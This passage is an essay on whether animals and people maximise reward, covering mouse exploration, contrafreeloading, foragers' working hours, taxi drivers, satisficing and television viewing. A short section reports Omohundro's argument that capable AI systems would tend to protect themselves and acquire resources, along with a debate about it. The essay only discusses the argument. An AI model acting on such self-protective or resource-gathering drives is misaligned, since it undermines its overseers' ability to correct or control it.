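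A mouse that left the port gave up very little water, because no more would come for 90 seconds and it could explore and be back in time for the next drop. Its leaving is therefore weak evidence of a failure to maximise water. The mice with water at home gave up even less. They used energy, and in the wild they would have risked meeting a predator, but the alternative was to sit in a familiar cage during the part of the day when mice are naturally active.

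Some of the time counted as exploration may also have been something else. Rosenberg and colleagues included all time in the labyrinth unless the mouse was heading straight for the water or the exit, so the figure includes grooming and the occasional nap. Mice are burrowing animals and may simply like tunnels. Some mice also fled into the labyrinth when a researcher lifted the cage lid in the morning.

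Their routes suggest that they were doing more than sheltering. The mice needed about 83 visits on average to see half of the dead ends, whereas a perfect searcher would need 32 and one that turned at random would need about 139. They rarely turned back at a junction and tended to alternate left and right turns. A simulated animal with only four such turning biases searched about 87 per cent as efficiently as the mice. A mouse can therefore gather information fairly well without working out what it is worth, just as Herbers's model animal could be lazy without working out the best time to stop foraging.

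### What information is worth

A maximiser might explore to find a better source of food. Suppose an animal knows of a patch that yields 5 units of food a day and discovers another that always yields either 0 or 8 a day, with equal chances. One day at the new patch is enough to find out which. The new patch yields 4 units on average that day, so the animal gives up an average of 1 unit by trying it. It can then stay if the patch yields 8 or return to the old one if it yields nothing.

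| Plan for ten days | Total if the new patch pays 8 | Total if it pays 0 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the known patch | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Try the new patch, then use the better one | 80 | 45 | 62.5 |

Exploring therefore yields an average of 12.5 units more than staying over the ten days. An observer who watched only the first day would see the animal choose the patch that yields less on average, and might conclude that it was not a maximiser. Whether exploring is better depends on how many days are left. An animal with one day left should stay where it is, but one with two days left averages 10.5 units by exploring and 10 by staying.

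Once the animal knows what the new patch yields, checking it again is useful only if the patch can change. Suppose the animal found the patch empty and, some time later, with ten days ahead of it again, thinks there is a probability p that the patch has permanently improved to 8 units a day. Checking once gets it 80 units if the patch has improved and 45 if it hasn't, or 45 + 35p on average. Staying away gets it 50, so checking is better when p is above 1/7. In a changing world, a maximiser should therefore return from time to time to places where it has found nothing.

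This could explain why the mice kept exploring after they had found the water. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the mice were continually surveying the labyrinth, perhaps expecting something new to turn up. A mouse gave up hardly any water to check, so checking would be worthwhile even at odds much lower than one in seven.

Several other experiments show that exploration can help an animal later. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice learned the shortest route to a shelter while they explored freely, before anything had threatened them. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice took 3 to 18 days to master a maze, and those that explored more at the start took fewer days. This is only a correlation, and the more exploratory mice may have been quicker learners anyway. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with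 and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) found that mice mastered a complex route through a three-dimensional labyrinth after a few rewards. Their computer model suggests that the mice did much of the learning before they found any reward, as Tolman's rats did.

None of this shows that a mouse explores because it foresees the benefit. Mice may have evolved to like exploring because it helped them escape, and a mouse today could be exploring for the intrinsic reward while also picking up information that may save its life. Some theorists think that animals maximise the variety of future paths open to them, which would also lead them to explore. We can distinguish these explanations only when an animal keeps exploring where information has no use, or stops where it would still be useful.

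### Play

Play is difficult to identify because an observer has to rule out many other purposes. Biologists often use five criteria set out by Gordon Burghardt. A playful action has no obvious immediate function, and the animal does it voluntarily or because it is rewarding in itself. The action differs in form from the serious version of the behaviour. The animal repeats the action, but not rigidly, and begins it when relaxed.

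In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues applied these criteria to 45 bumblebees. The bees could walk along a clear path from their nest to a feeding area with as much sugar water and pollen as they wanted. Nine loose wooden balls lay on one side of the path, and nine balls stuck to the floor were on the other. The researchers opened the arena for three hours a day over 18 days. Bees left the path, climbed onto the loose balls and rolled them 910 times in all, and one bee did it 117 times. Younger bees rolled more balls than older ones, which fits the pattern of play in many mammals.

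The researchers then tested whether the balls were rewarding. Queen Mary University of London's *First ever study shows bumble bees play* reports that another 42 bees had access to two chambers of different colours, one with movable balls and one with no objects. When the researchers later removed the balls and gave the bees a choice, the bees preferred the colour of the chamber where the balls had been. This is much better evidence than the rolling alone, because the bees could easily have shown no preference. However, the other chamber had been empty, so the bees may have liked having something to climb on or investigate, whether or not it rolled. A chamber with balls glued to the floor would have been a useful comparison.

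Rolling balls might still help bumblebees later. They have to handle flowers to get nectar and pollen, and they become faster with experience, so Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that handling other objects could be practice. Burghardt's first criterion for play excludes only an immediate function, so an activity can count as play whether or not it benefits the animal later.

A dog often invites another to play by lowering its front legs and keeping its hindquarters raised. The two may then take turns chasing each other, which would be strange in a real hunt. Both puppies and adult dogs do this. They may be practising skills or strengthening a bond, and people may have bred dogs to stay playful because they enjoyed playing with them.

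Play can work as a reward for a dog. Handlers of dogs that search for drugs or explosives commonly reward a find with a ball or a game of tug. The dog searches suitcases in order to play, which makes the game a reward by our definition. The game also includes the handler's attention, so it is unclear how much of the reward comes from the ball.

### Working for food that is free

In the experiments described so far, the animals gave up little or no food. Contrafreeloading, in which an animal works for food although the same food is freely available, seems to challenge maximisation more directly. In 1963 the psychologist G. D. Jensen reported that rats trained to press a bar for food kept pressing even when the cage held a dish of the same food. The more often a rat's presses had produced food in training, the stronger its preference for pressing.

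Pigs, starlings, grizzly bears and people have since done similar things. Bean (1999) points out that some of the evidence comes from species, such as starlings, rats and pigeons, that researchers have also used to show that animals maximise their rate of food intake. An animal may therefore look like a good maximiser in one apparatus and a poor one in another.

Contrafreeloading is not reliable, even in rats. In an attempt to repeat the effect with hungry rats, only 3 of 25 preferred pressing a bar for food to eating free food, and thirsty rats preferred free water even more strongly. Hunger and extra effort both make contrafreeloading less common. We would expect this if working brings some benefit besides food, because that benefit has to outweigh the animal's need to eat and the effort of the work.

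The benefit might be information. Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, argued that animals work for food to update their estimate of a source that is worse at present but could unexpectedly become the best, as in the example of the empty patch. An experiment on Mongolian gerbils, described in *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens*, supports their argument. The gerbils preferred the food that was harder to reach when the food was hidden, but took the easy food when they could see both and didn't need to dig to find out about either.

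Luck Lab's *Contra-freeloading*, a blog post from the University of California, Davis, objects that animals sometimes press a lever far more often than they would need to if they only wanted to know whether it still worked. It also mentions monkeys that worked to find out how large their next reward would be, although knowing didn't affect whether they got it. Those monkeys seem to have wanted information for its own sake. If so, information would be an intrinsic reward, and an animal might seek more of it than it could ever use.

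Jensen's rats may also have pressed out of habit, because they had learned to press for food before the free dish appeared. If they kept pressing only because of their training, they were not maximising anything. Some evidence supports the habit explanation. Rats became more willing to take free food when experimenters changed its flavour, as if the familiar taste had been a cue to press again.

But habits from training cannot explain every case. *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats* (Coburn and Tarte, 1976) describes an experiment with eight rats that had never pressed a lever. They were put in chambers where they could get food either by pressing a lever or for free. The rats raised in bare surroundings quickly learned to press and came to prefer it, while those raised in more interesting surroundings did not learn. The result is tentative because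 there were only eight rats, but it suggests that pressing the lever relieved boredom and was less rewarding for rats used to more interesting surroundings.

### Dogs and cats at dinner

Contrafreeloading does not seem to be common in every species. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, tested 38 dogs in their own homes. Owners put half of each meal on a tray and hid the other half in a snuffle mat, which has strips of fleece that a dog has to search with its nose. Over about ten meals each, the dogs went to the mat first only 26 per cent of the time on average.

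One dog, a mixed breed called Karma, went to the mat first at eight meals out of ten, which the researchers counted as a preference for working. That is weak evidence even about Karma, because a dog choosing at random would score eight or more about one time in 18. In a group of 38 dogs with no preference, we would expect about two to score that high.

The researchers also found that 30 of the dogs went to the mat first at least once, and that all 38 at some point left food on the tray, searched the mat and then returned to the tray. They describe this as a willingness to contrafreeload. However, the choice didn't require much extra effort. Fourteen of the dogs ate everything in both places at every meal. A dog that is going to eat all its food has to search the mat eventually, so starting there delays some of the easy food but adds no work.

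Cats were even less interested in working. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, gave cats a choice between a tray and a plastic puzzle that they had to scoop food out of with their paws. They expected most of the cats to prefer the puzzle. Three of the 20 cats refused to eat from it during training. Of the remaining 17, none ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, though two ate the same amount from each. Eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle. In an earlier laboratory experiment, all six cats had finished the free food before working for more, but those cats had been kept hungry, while Delgado and colleagues fed theirs normally.

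The cats come closer than the rats to maximising reward if we count only food and effort. Delgado and colleagues suggest that cats conserve energy whenever they can, and mention research in which feral cats spent almost 90 per cent of their time inactive and less than 1 per cent hunting. But cats will interrupt a meal to hunt more prey, so they do not always prefer the food in front of them. They may find stalking a mouse more rewarding than scooping dry food out of a plastic tunnel.

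Rothkoff and colleagues think the results for both species support the information theory, because pets get regular meals and have little need to keep track of other sources. This explanation is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict the results. If the dogs had preferred the mat, the theory could have explained that too, since dogs descend from scavengers, which need to keep searching. The researchers propose comparing pets with free-ranging dogs and wolves. If the theory is right, animals whose meals are less certain should work more for food than pets that are equally well fed.

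### When curiosity should stop

Intrinsic reward is the easiest of these explanations to misuse, so it is especially important to specify the reward before looking at the behaviour. Some of the experiments come close to this. If the rats had refused to press the bar for a run, or the bees had ignored the colour of the chamber, that would have counted against the claim that the activity was a reward.

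Another test is whether the animal stops once it has what it was supposedly after. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, distinguish a general wish for stimulation from curiosity about a particular thing, which ends once it is satisfied. For example, someone who has just finished a gripping novel may go straight back to the bookshop to buy a different one.

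Both the thirsty mice and the others kept exploring the labyrinth throughout the night, and a typical mouse made about 15,000 decisions. The thirsty mice explored only a little less as the night went on, with exploration falling from 92 to 75 per cent of their time in the labyrinth. If the mice had wanted only to learn the layout, they should have lost interest as they learned it. This is good evidence against a reward for learning a fixed layout, but not against a reward for checking whether anything has changed or for moving through tunnels.

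Rosenberg and colleagues found that a mouse was most likely to enter the labyrinth immediately after returning to its cage, and that the likelihood fell to about a quarter of that level over the next minute. This seems to contradict some researchers' proposal that curiosity works like hunger, building up over time and subsiding when the animal explores, because a mouse's curiosity should then be weakest just after it returns. It is also a problem for the idea that mice were making occasional checks, because little could have changed in a few seconds. The researchers suggest that a mouse may have returned briefly to make sure that the way home was still open, or that the cage seemed especially dull straight after the labyrinth.

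The pattern could also arise because mice make two kinds of visit to the cage. On some visits a mouse may only look in, while on others it comes home to eat or sleep. If the short visits end within seconds, a mouse still in the cage after a minute is probably there to eat or sleep and is less likely to leave soon. The rate of leaving would then fall even if exploration did satisfy curiosity for a while.

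Rosenberg and colleagues propose a better test: shutting mice out of the labyrinth for several hours to see whether they explore more when it reopens. If they do, curiosity may work like hunger, though a reward maximiser whose interest recovers with time would behave the same way. If they don't, it will be harder to argue that mice explore to correct an error that builds up while they are shut out.

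## People who stop working when they have enough

People often stop working for food or money while they could still get more. Anthropologists have measured how long foragers (people who live by hunting and collecting wild plants) work, and economists have studied when taxi drivers go home. Both want to know whether people stop at a fixed amount or, as a maximiser would, weigh what another hour of work would bring against an hour of rest.

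### How long foragers work

In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society". He wrote in *The Original Affluent Society* that people can become affluent "either by producing much or desiring little", and he thought foragers had done the second. Their material wants were "finite and few", and their simple tools could satisfy them. He estimated from field studies in Australia and southern Africa that an adult forager spent three to five hours a day on food.

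His best-known evidence came from the anthropologist Richard Lee, who spent four weeks in 1964 at a camp of !Kung people in the Kalahari Desert. Lee noted when each adult left to look for food and when they came back. On average, adults looked for food on 2.4 days a week, which Lee later estimated at about 20 hours. Even the man who hunted most went out on only 16 of the 28 days and spent no more than 32 hours a week hunting.

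Kaplan's *The Darker Side of the “Original Affluent Society”* (2000) collects the objections to these figures. The main one is that Lee had left out the work people did in camp. The anthropologists Kristen Hawkes and James O'Connell were surprised that the Alyawarra of central Australia needed two to five times as long as the !Kung to feed themselves, despite having similar land and tools. The difference arose because Hawkes and O'Connell had counted the time spent processing food. When Lee added tool-making, cooking, fetching water and other housework, the !Kung working week rose to 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women. He pointed out that people in industrial societies do about 40 hours of chores a week on top of their jobs.

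The Australian evidence was weaker still. One of the groups was nine adults from a mission station. They had no children to feed, and researchers had persuaded them to live on wild food for eleven days. By the fifth day, several of the men were so tired of the diet that they walked to a settlement to buy flour and rice.

Three later projects recorded what people were doing at particular moments of the day, which captures work in camp as well as hunting trips. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) analysed 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small-scale societies, most of which farmed, either alongside foraging or instead of it. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, 2019) used observations made four times a day in ten camps in the northern Philippines.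 *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2021) compared Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia, who forage and farm, with other societies.

| People | Hours of work a week | What counts as work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| !Kung | About 20 | Trips to find food | Kaplan, citing Lee |
| !Kung | Men 44.5, women 40.1 | The same, plus tool-making and housework | Kaplan, citing Lee |
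| Eight small-scale societies, people who do no commercial work | Men 45–47, women 53 | Getting and preparing food, making things, housework, childcare, learning | Bhui and colleagues |
| Agta | About 24 | Work outside camp | Dyble and colleagues |
| Agta | About 55 | The same, plus chores and childcare | Dyble and colleagues |
| Hadza | Men 50, women 40 | Getting, processing and eating food, making tools, fetching water and firewood | Kraft and colleagues |
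| Other hunter-gatherers | Men 33, women 28 | Food work, without tool-making, eating, water or firewood | Kraft and colleagues |

The Agta figures are shares of daylight time converted into hours, assuming a 12-hour day. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Hadza total includes meals and the longer Agta total includes looking after children. Even so, given these totals, a working week of 15 or 20 hours is very hard to defend unless work means only finding food, a definition that would exclude most jobs in a modern city.

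There is also no sharp line between work and leisure. Kaplan asks why lunch with a client should count as work if walking to a neighbouring camp to keep up a family tie does not. Among the Agta, leisure included socialising, resting, playing and sleeping in the daytime, and took up about 30 hours of daylight a week. Adults spent 72 per cent of that time in company, so some of it may have helped them share food or learn skills.

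Foragers therefore do have free time, though less than Sahlins thought. Kaplan objects that Sahlins had little direct evidence about what foragers wanted, and that his main reason for thinking their wants were limited was that they worked less than they could. This is the same mistake as inferring a man's reward from whatever he chooses. Many foragers have wanted shotguns, vehicles and televisions when they had the chance to buy them. The demographer Nancy Howell, who lived with the !Kung for two years, reported that they were thin and often complained of hunger, so the fact that they stopped looking for food doesn't show that they had all they wanted.

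More work may have brought them too little. In 1974 high winds destroyed most of the nut crop in one !Kung area, and heavy rain scattered the game. By August people had stopped working. They said there was nothing worth hunting or gathering. The G/wi of the central Kalahari rest in the shade from about 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., hours when walking in the sun could give them heatstroke. A reward maximiser would also rest in both situations.

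### The model of labour and leisure

Economists usually explain working hours by treating leisure as something that people want, like food. Suppose a person is awake for 16 hours and works for h of them. Each hour of work brings in w units of consumption, so w is the wage, or a forager's hourly catch. The person consumes wh units, has 16 − h hours of leisure, and chooses h to maximise this utility:

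U = ½ ln(wh) + ½ ln(16 − h)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises ever more slowly, so each further unit of food or hour of leisure adds less utility than the one before. Working slightly longer raises utility at a rate of 1/(2h) through consumption and lowers it at a rate of 1/(2(16 − h)) through lost leisure. The gain is larger than the loss until h = 16 − h, so the best choice is eight hours of work.

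The number of hours the person works does not depend on the wage. Since ln(wh) equals ln w + ln h, doubling the wage adds the same amount to utility however long the person works, so it gives no reason to work more or less. Someone who gathers 10 units an hour works for eight hours and brings home 80. If they could gather 20 units an hour, they would still work for eight hours and bring home 160. A resource maximiser would work for all 16 hours in both cases.

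This result depends on two effects that happen to cancel out. A higher wage makes each hour of leisure cost more in lost consumption, which is a reason to work longer. Economists call this the substitution effect. But a higher wage also makes the person richer and better able to afford time off, which is the income effect. Small changes in the person's circumstances upset the balance:

| Circumstances | Best hours at 10 units an hour | Best hours at 20 units an hour |
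|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 8 |
| Only consumption above a basic 40 units adds utility | 10 | 9 |
| Receives 40 units without working | 6 | 7 |
| Cannot use more than 80 units | 8 | 4 |

All four people are perfect utility maximisers. When gathering gets easier, the last one brings home the same amount and takes four more hours off, just as Sahlins's foragers with finite wants would. The Australian anthropologist Jon Altman and a co-author described a real limit on production of this kind. Aboriginal clans used to move often, and their food either spoiled or could not be carried, so they had little reason to produce more than they could use.

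Kraft and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how people respond when an hour of work yields more food. On average, societies that grew some of their food obtained about 2,160 kilocalories per hour of work, compared with about 730 for hunter-gatherers. If everyone worked for a fixed amount of food, the growers would have needed only about a third of the time. But they worked 4.1 hours a day and the hunter-gatherers 4.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The growers took most of the gain as extra food, producing about 7,500 kilocalories a day per worker, while the hunter-gatherers produced about 3,100.

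This looks much more like the first row of the table than the last. The comparison is rough, though, because the societies differ in many other ways, and average working time among the growers ranged from 1.8 to 8.5 hours a day. The extra food may also have gone to feed more children rather than to give each person more. In *All in a Day's Work*, Estrada (2021) quotes Michael Gurven, an anthropologist on the team, as saying that humans are good at getting "the biggest return for the least effort". The team's figures suggest that when people find a way to get food with less effort, they often use it to get more food.

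Among the Agta, people who mainly farmed worked outside camp for about 30 hours a week, while those who only foraged did so for about 20, according to the University of Cambridge. Women accounted for most of the difference. In the camps that farmed most, they had half as much leisure as women in the camps that only foraged. Men's leisure did not change significantly, and Dyble and colleagues suggest that men may already have been close to the minimum rest they needed. Nobody measured whether an hour of farming brought in more than an hour of fishing, so we cannot tell whether people who farmed worked longer because each hour brought in more or because farming took longer to feed a family.

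Bhui and colleagues found that men who did only commercial work had workweeks 10 to 15 hours longer than men who did none, while women worked about the same hours either way. The substitution effect could explain the men's longer hours, because a market gives people more to buy with what they earn. So could Sahlins's view that markets make people want more. Bhui also told MIT Sloan that men in physically demanding work may do fewer hours because it tires them out. The data cannot separate these explanations. But in industrial countries, working hours have fallen over the past century, as they would if the income effect had become stronger than the substitution effect.

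The labour–leisure model is consistent with people working more hours, fewer hours or the same number when their wages rise. Under the model, a maximiser could therefore take time off, but because any change in hours fits it, people's working hours are poor evidence that they maximise anything.

### Taxi drivers and the daily target

A stricter test needs a wage that changes from day to day while the worker's tastes stay the same. New York taxi drivers nearly meet these conditions. In the 1990s a driver typically rented a cab for a 12-hour shift at a fixed fee, kept the fares and could go home early. Hourly earnings varied from day to day with the weather, the day of the week and whether there was a conference in town.

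In 1997 the economists Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler published a study of drivers' trip sheets. They found that drivers tended to stop earlier on days when they were earning more per hour. They proposed that many drivers set themselves a daily earnings target and went home when they reached it. Stopping short of the target would feel like a loss, so a driver would keep working to avoid that.

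An income target is expensive. Suppose a driver wants $240 a day and earns $20 an hour on a slow day and $30 on a busy one:

| Plan | Hours on the slow day | Hours on the busy day | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at $240 | 12 | 8 | $480 |
| Work the same hours each day | 10 | 10 | $500 |
| Work longer on the busy day | 8 | 12 | $520 |

The driver works 20 hours under every plan. Working ten hours each day earns $20 more than stopping at the target and avoids a 12-hour shift, so it is better for anyone who wants more money and finds long shifts tiring. Camerer and his colleagues estimated that the real drivers could have earned about 5 per cent more by spreading the same hours evenly, and about 10 per cent more by working longer on good days.

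Drivers can save money from one day to the next, so a maximiser should work when the pay is good and rest when it is bad. A daily target could still make sense for a driver who had to spend each day's money that day. The labour–leisure model treats each day separately, and the forager who cannot use more than 80 units was right to stop at 80.

Another problem was that the researchers calculated a driver's hourly wage by dividing the day's income by the hours worked. If a trip sheet overstated the hours, it would show a longer day and a lower wage, and enough errors like this would make it seem that drivers worked longer when the pay was worse. Camerer and his colleagues tried to avoid this by predicting each driver's wage from what other drivers earned that day.

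In 2005, Henry Farber, an economist at Princeton, took a different approach, using the trip sheets of 21 drivers for almost 600 shifts to study whether a driver stopped or carried on after each fare. The chance of stopping depended mainly on how many hours the driver had worked. Once Farber allowed for this, the money the driver had made so far had little effect. Drivers seemed to go home because they were tired rather than because they had hit a target.

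His study was small, but in 2015 he published a much larger one, based on records of every taxi trip in New York from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more per hour, even when the higher pay was unexpected. New drivers who responded less to higher pay were more likely to leave the job. Those who stayed learned quickly to work longer on good days.

Farber also reconsidered why taxis are hard to find in the rain. According to the target theory, drivers reach their earnings target sooner on wet days and go home. The records showed that drivers earned no more per hour in the rain, probably because traffic was slower, so they could not have been reaching their targets early. There were still fewer taxis on the street, and Farber suggested that this was because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

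Targets may still affect when drivers stop. In 2021 Neil Thakral and Linh Tô reported from New York's 2013 taxi records that drivers were more likely to stop after earning more in the last few hours, while money from early in the shift had much less effect. They proposed that drivers have a target that adjusts during the shift. In their account, a driver who earns well in the morning comes to expect those earnings, but a sudden run of good fares in the afternoon makes him more inclined to finish.

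These studies are more informative than the foragers' working hours, for two reasons. The researchers named the reward, money, before looking at the drivers' choices, and drivers with an income target would work less on a good day, whereas maximisers would work more. Farber found strong evidence against a fixed daily target for most drivers. His evidence does not show that they chose the best possible hours, since a driver could work a little longer on good days and still miss many chances to earn more.

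### Satisficing

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought that people rarely look for the best option and instead search until they find one that is good enough. He called this satisficing. In a 1956 paper he described an imaginary organism that needs only food and can only rest, explore and get food. It can survive without maximising anything, because it only has to find its next meal before it starves, and it can rest when it has eaten enough.

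A satisficer has what Simon called an aspiration level, the least it will accept. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide to take the first offer of at least £280,000. They will often turn down lower offers, but will stop looking once one reaches that price, even though a better offer might have arrived the following week.

A maximiser would stop looking too if searching were costly. Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be anything from £200,000 to £300,000, and each week of waiting costs the seller £2,000. A seller with an offer of £280,000 has a one-in-five chance of a better one next week. A better offer would be £10,000 higher on average, so waiting is worth a fifth of £10,000, or £2,000, which is exactly what it costs. The seller should therefore accept the first offer above £280,000.

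The satisficer and the maximiser in this example behave identically and differ only in how they chose the £280,000. The maximiser calculated it from the range of offers and the cost of waiting. If that cost rises to £8,000 a week, the maximiser's threshold drops at once to £260,000, where waiting another week brings a 40 per cent chance of gaining £20,000 on average. The satisficer might have taken the figure from a neighbour's sale, and has no reason to change it until several disappointing weeks have passed.

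Simon expected aspiration levels to adjust in this way, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are not. After enough experience, a satisficer's threshold may end up close to the maximiser's. But he doubted that people could do the maximiser's calculation in most real situations. A seller seldom knows the full range of offers, and it takes effort to find out and further effort to decide how long to keep looking.

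Maximisers and satisficers are easier to tell apart when searching takes no time or effort. If three buyers offer £281,000, £290,000 and £299,000 on the same morning, a maximiser takes the £299,000, while a strict satisficer takes the first acceptable offer they read. Hardly anyone would sell for £281,000 after seeing the other two offers. Satisficing is therefore more believable when people have to search for their options, as a forager does, than when the options are already in front of them.

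### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early version of the instrumental convergence argument, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that almost any capable AI system with goals would try to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that humans do not behave like this. People often make no effort to become more rational, some dull their minds for pleasure, and many reject high-powered careers.

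Someone replied that Omohundro had never claimed that people maximise money. People gather resources to spend them on what they want, which includes leisure. If people spent their savings on a trip to Tahiti, it would be strange to conclude that they had not been saving for things like that. Another participant accepted this about careers but thought that giving up mental sharpness for pleasure showed that people don't value rationality. The answer was that rationality is also a means to other ends, and that any agent would trade a means for an end if the terms were good enough.

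The reply works against the critic's examples, since someone who spends resources may still have wanted them. But it does not settle how much an agent should gather before it starts to spend. The person who replied gave several reasons why humans might start spending early: learning takes time that they could use to earn, their working lives are short, and they discount the future heavily, often by more than 10 per cent a year. The same person claimed that hardly any AI would face these limits.

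A patient enough agent might put off spending indefinitely. Suppose savings grow by 5 per cent a year and each pound is worth the same to the agent however many it has. An agent that discounts by 10 per cent a year values next year's £105 at about £95 today, so it spends its £100 now. One that discounts by 3 per cent values the £105 at about £102, so it waits. A year later the same calculation applies, so it waits again, and it keeps saving until something else, such as old age, gives it a reason to stop.

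## Watching television

Few people put off enjoyment as long as a patient saver would. Americans aged 15 and over watched television for an average of 2.6 hours a day in 2025, half their leisure time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). Interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people and asked each to describe the previous day, activity by activity.

| Group | Television, hours a day | Games and leisure computer use | All leisure |
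|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 15–19 | 1.48 | 1.53 | 5.66 |
| Aged 35–44 | 1.76 | 0.44 | 3.89 |
| Aged 55–64 | 3.06 | 0.26 | 5.21 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.43 | 0.48 | 7.39 |
| Full-time workers | 1.92 | 0.47 | 3.99 |
| Part-time workers | 2.21 | 0.76 | 4.89 |
| Not employed | 3.57 | 0.76 | 6.66 |

People without jobs had 2.7 hours more leisure a day than full-time workers, and television accounted for just over 60 per cent of the difference. Many of the people without jobs are retired, so age may explain part of the difference.

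British figures are higher, partly because they include online video. People in the UK watched 4 hours 30 minutes of television and video a day at home in 2024, according to Ofcom's *Tuning into YouTube* (2025), a summary of the communications regulator's yearly report. Broadcast television made up 56 per cent of this. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that people aged 16 to 24 watched 17 minutes of live television a day and that broadcasters' programmes made up less than a quarter of their viewing at home. For people aged 75 and over, the share was 90 per cent.

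Total viewing at home fell in 2025 (Meier, *Younger Audiences "Reaching Saturation" in Streaming Finds Ofcom*, 2026), but YouTube viewing at home rose by 18 per cent to 41 minutes a day (Ofcom, *Media Nations 2026 UK report*, 2026). British adults spent about four and a half hours a day online (Reuters, *Britons watch YouTube for 51 minutes a day, regulator Ofcom says*, 2025). This overlaps with their video viewing time.

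Television is a good counterexample to resource maximisation because an evening of it usually brings no food, money, skill or status. A documentary can teach something, and colleagues may talk about last night's drama at work, but these benefits are unlikely to justify two or three hours of watching every day.

The obvious reply is that viewers are maximising pleasure. Researchers can measure pleasure separately, rather than inferring it from the fact that people watch, by asking people how they feel while watching and comparing this with how they feel at other times.

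### How people feel while they watch

The psychologists Robert Kubey and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave volunteers beepers and signalled them at random six to eight times a day for a week. At each beep, the volunteers wrote down what they were doing and how they felt. This technique, called experience sampling, doesn't rely on people remembering how much they enjoyed something. *Television Addiction Is No Mere Metaphor*, Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi's article in Scientific American, reports that volunteers who were watching television said they felt relaxed and passive. Across nine studies using this method, people felt less alert in front of the television than during almost any other activity.

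Kubey also found that people got less satisfaction from television the longer they watched. He told Education Week (*Tune In, Zone Out*, 1990) that "the more you use it, the less you get out of it", and that viewers' passivity made it harder for them to get up and do something active. Falling satisfaction is consistent with maximising reward, since the tenth berry is also worth less than the first. A maximiser would keep watching until something else became more rewarding.

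Many other activities seem to be more enjoyable than watching television. *Does watching TV make us happy?* (Frey, Benesch and Stutzer, 2007) reviews studies of how people felt during the day. In experience-sampling studies, television ranked in the lower part of the scale, close to reading, work, hobbies and idling, and well below eating, socialising, sport and sex. In another study, 900 women in Texas reconstructed their previous day, and television ranked about midway among their activities.

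These rankings do not show that the viewers chose badly, because the more enjoyable activities often take some arranging. Suppose a woman has two free hours. She could spend one hour travelling, which is worth 1 unit of pleasure to her, and the other with a friend, which is worth 6. Or she could watch television for both hours, at 4 units an hour. Television would bring her 8 units and the visit 7, so she should stay in, even though she enjoys her friend's company more than any programme. She may also be too tired for sport at ten in the evening, or have nobody to play with.

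People's mood before viewing further complicates the comparison. In another experience-sampling study, Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi found that people were in lower spirits before evenings of heavy viewing than before evenings of light viewing. If people watch more when they already feel bad, television may not be the cause of their low mood during a long evening of viewing.

### Heavy viewers and life satisfaction

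Watching television could be pleasant at the time and still be a poor choice overall if it leaves people short of sleep, friends or progress at work. To look for such harms, Frey and his colleagues used a survey of 42,021 people in 22 European countries from 2002 and 2003. Respondents reported how long they watched television on an average weekday and rated their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The researchers compared people with similar incomes, ages, family circumstances and jobs.

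People who watched television for more than two and a half hours a day were 0.18 points less satisfied than those who watched for less than half an hour. That is a small difference. By comparison, unemployed people looking for work were 1.11 points less satisfied than employees.

Frey and colleagues expected television to do the most harm to people who could put their time to good use. They found that among employees who could largely choose their own working hours, those who watched for more than two and a half hours were 0.38 points less satisfied than the lightest viewers. Among employees with little choice over their hours, the gap was 0.14 points and could have been due to chance. The researchers argued that unhappiness could not easily explain this pattern, because it is hard to see why unhappiness would make only people with flexible hours watch more television.

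Their own figures give a reason for doubt. Among the employees with flexible hours, even people who watched for between half an hour and an hour and a half were 0.33 points less satisfied than the lightest viewers, and those who watched no television were 0.36 points less satisfied. If too much television were the problem, people who never watched it should have been doing well. The lightest viewers, who made up only 7 per cent of this group, may have been unusual. The researchers' other comparison fits their theory better. Among managers, professionals and self-employed people who watched at least some television, satisfaction fell steadily as viewing rose, while among retired and unemployed people there was no clear link. But the managers, professionals and self-employed people who never watched were still 0.24 points less satisfied than the lightest viewers, though this gap could have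 been due to chance.

Frey and his colleagues acknowledged that their data could not show whether television made people unhappy or unhappy people watched more television. They wrote that finding out would require an outside event that changed how much television people could watch, but they did not know of a suitable one.

### A new channel in West Germany

In *Television, health, and happiness*, Chadi and Hoffmann (2026) found such an event. West Germany had only public television until the 1980s. When commercial channels began, cable reached few homes, so for several years many people could watch the new channels only if they lived near a public transmitter that happened to have a spare frequency. The strongest of these frequencies covered a large area in the west of the country. In 1987, before that frequency came into use, people in the area were much like people elsewhere.

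An annual survey was already following the same people. By 1989, those with the strongest signal were watching about 1.6 hours more television a week than they otherwise would have. Their life satisfaction had risen by 0.29 points on the 11-point scale, compared with people elsewhere, and there was no sign that their health had suffered. They remained more satisfied in most years up to 1992. Yet heavy viewers in the same survey were less satisfied than light viewers, as in Frey's data. Chadi and Hoffmann conclude that unhappy people tend to watch more, and that television itself made people happier.

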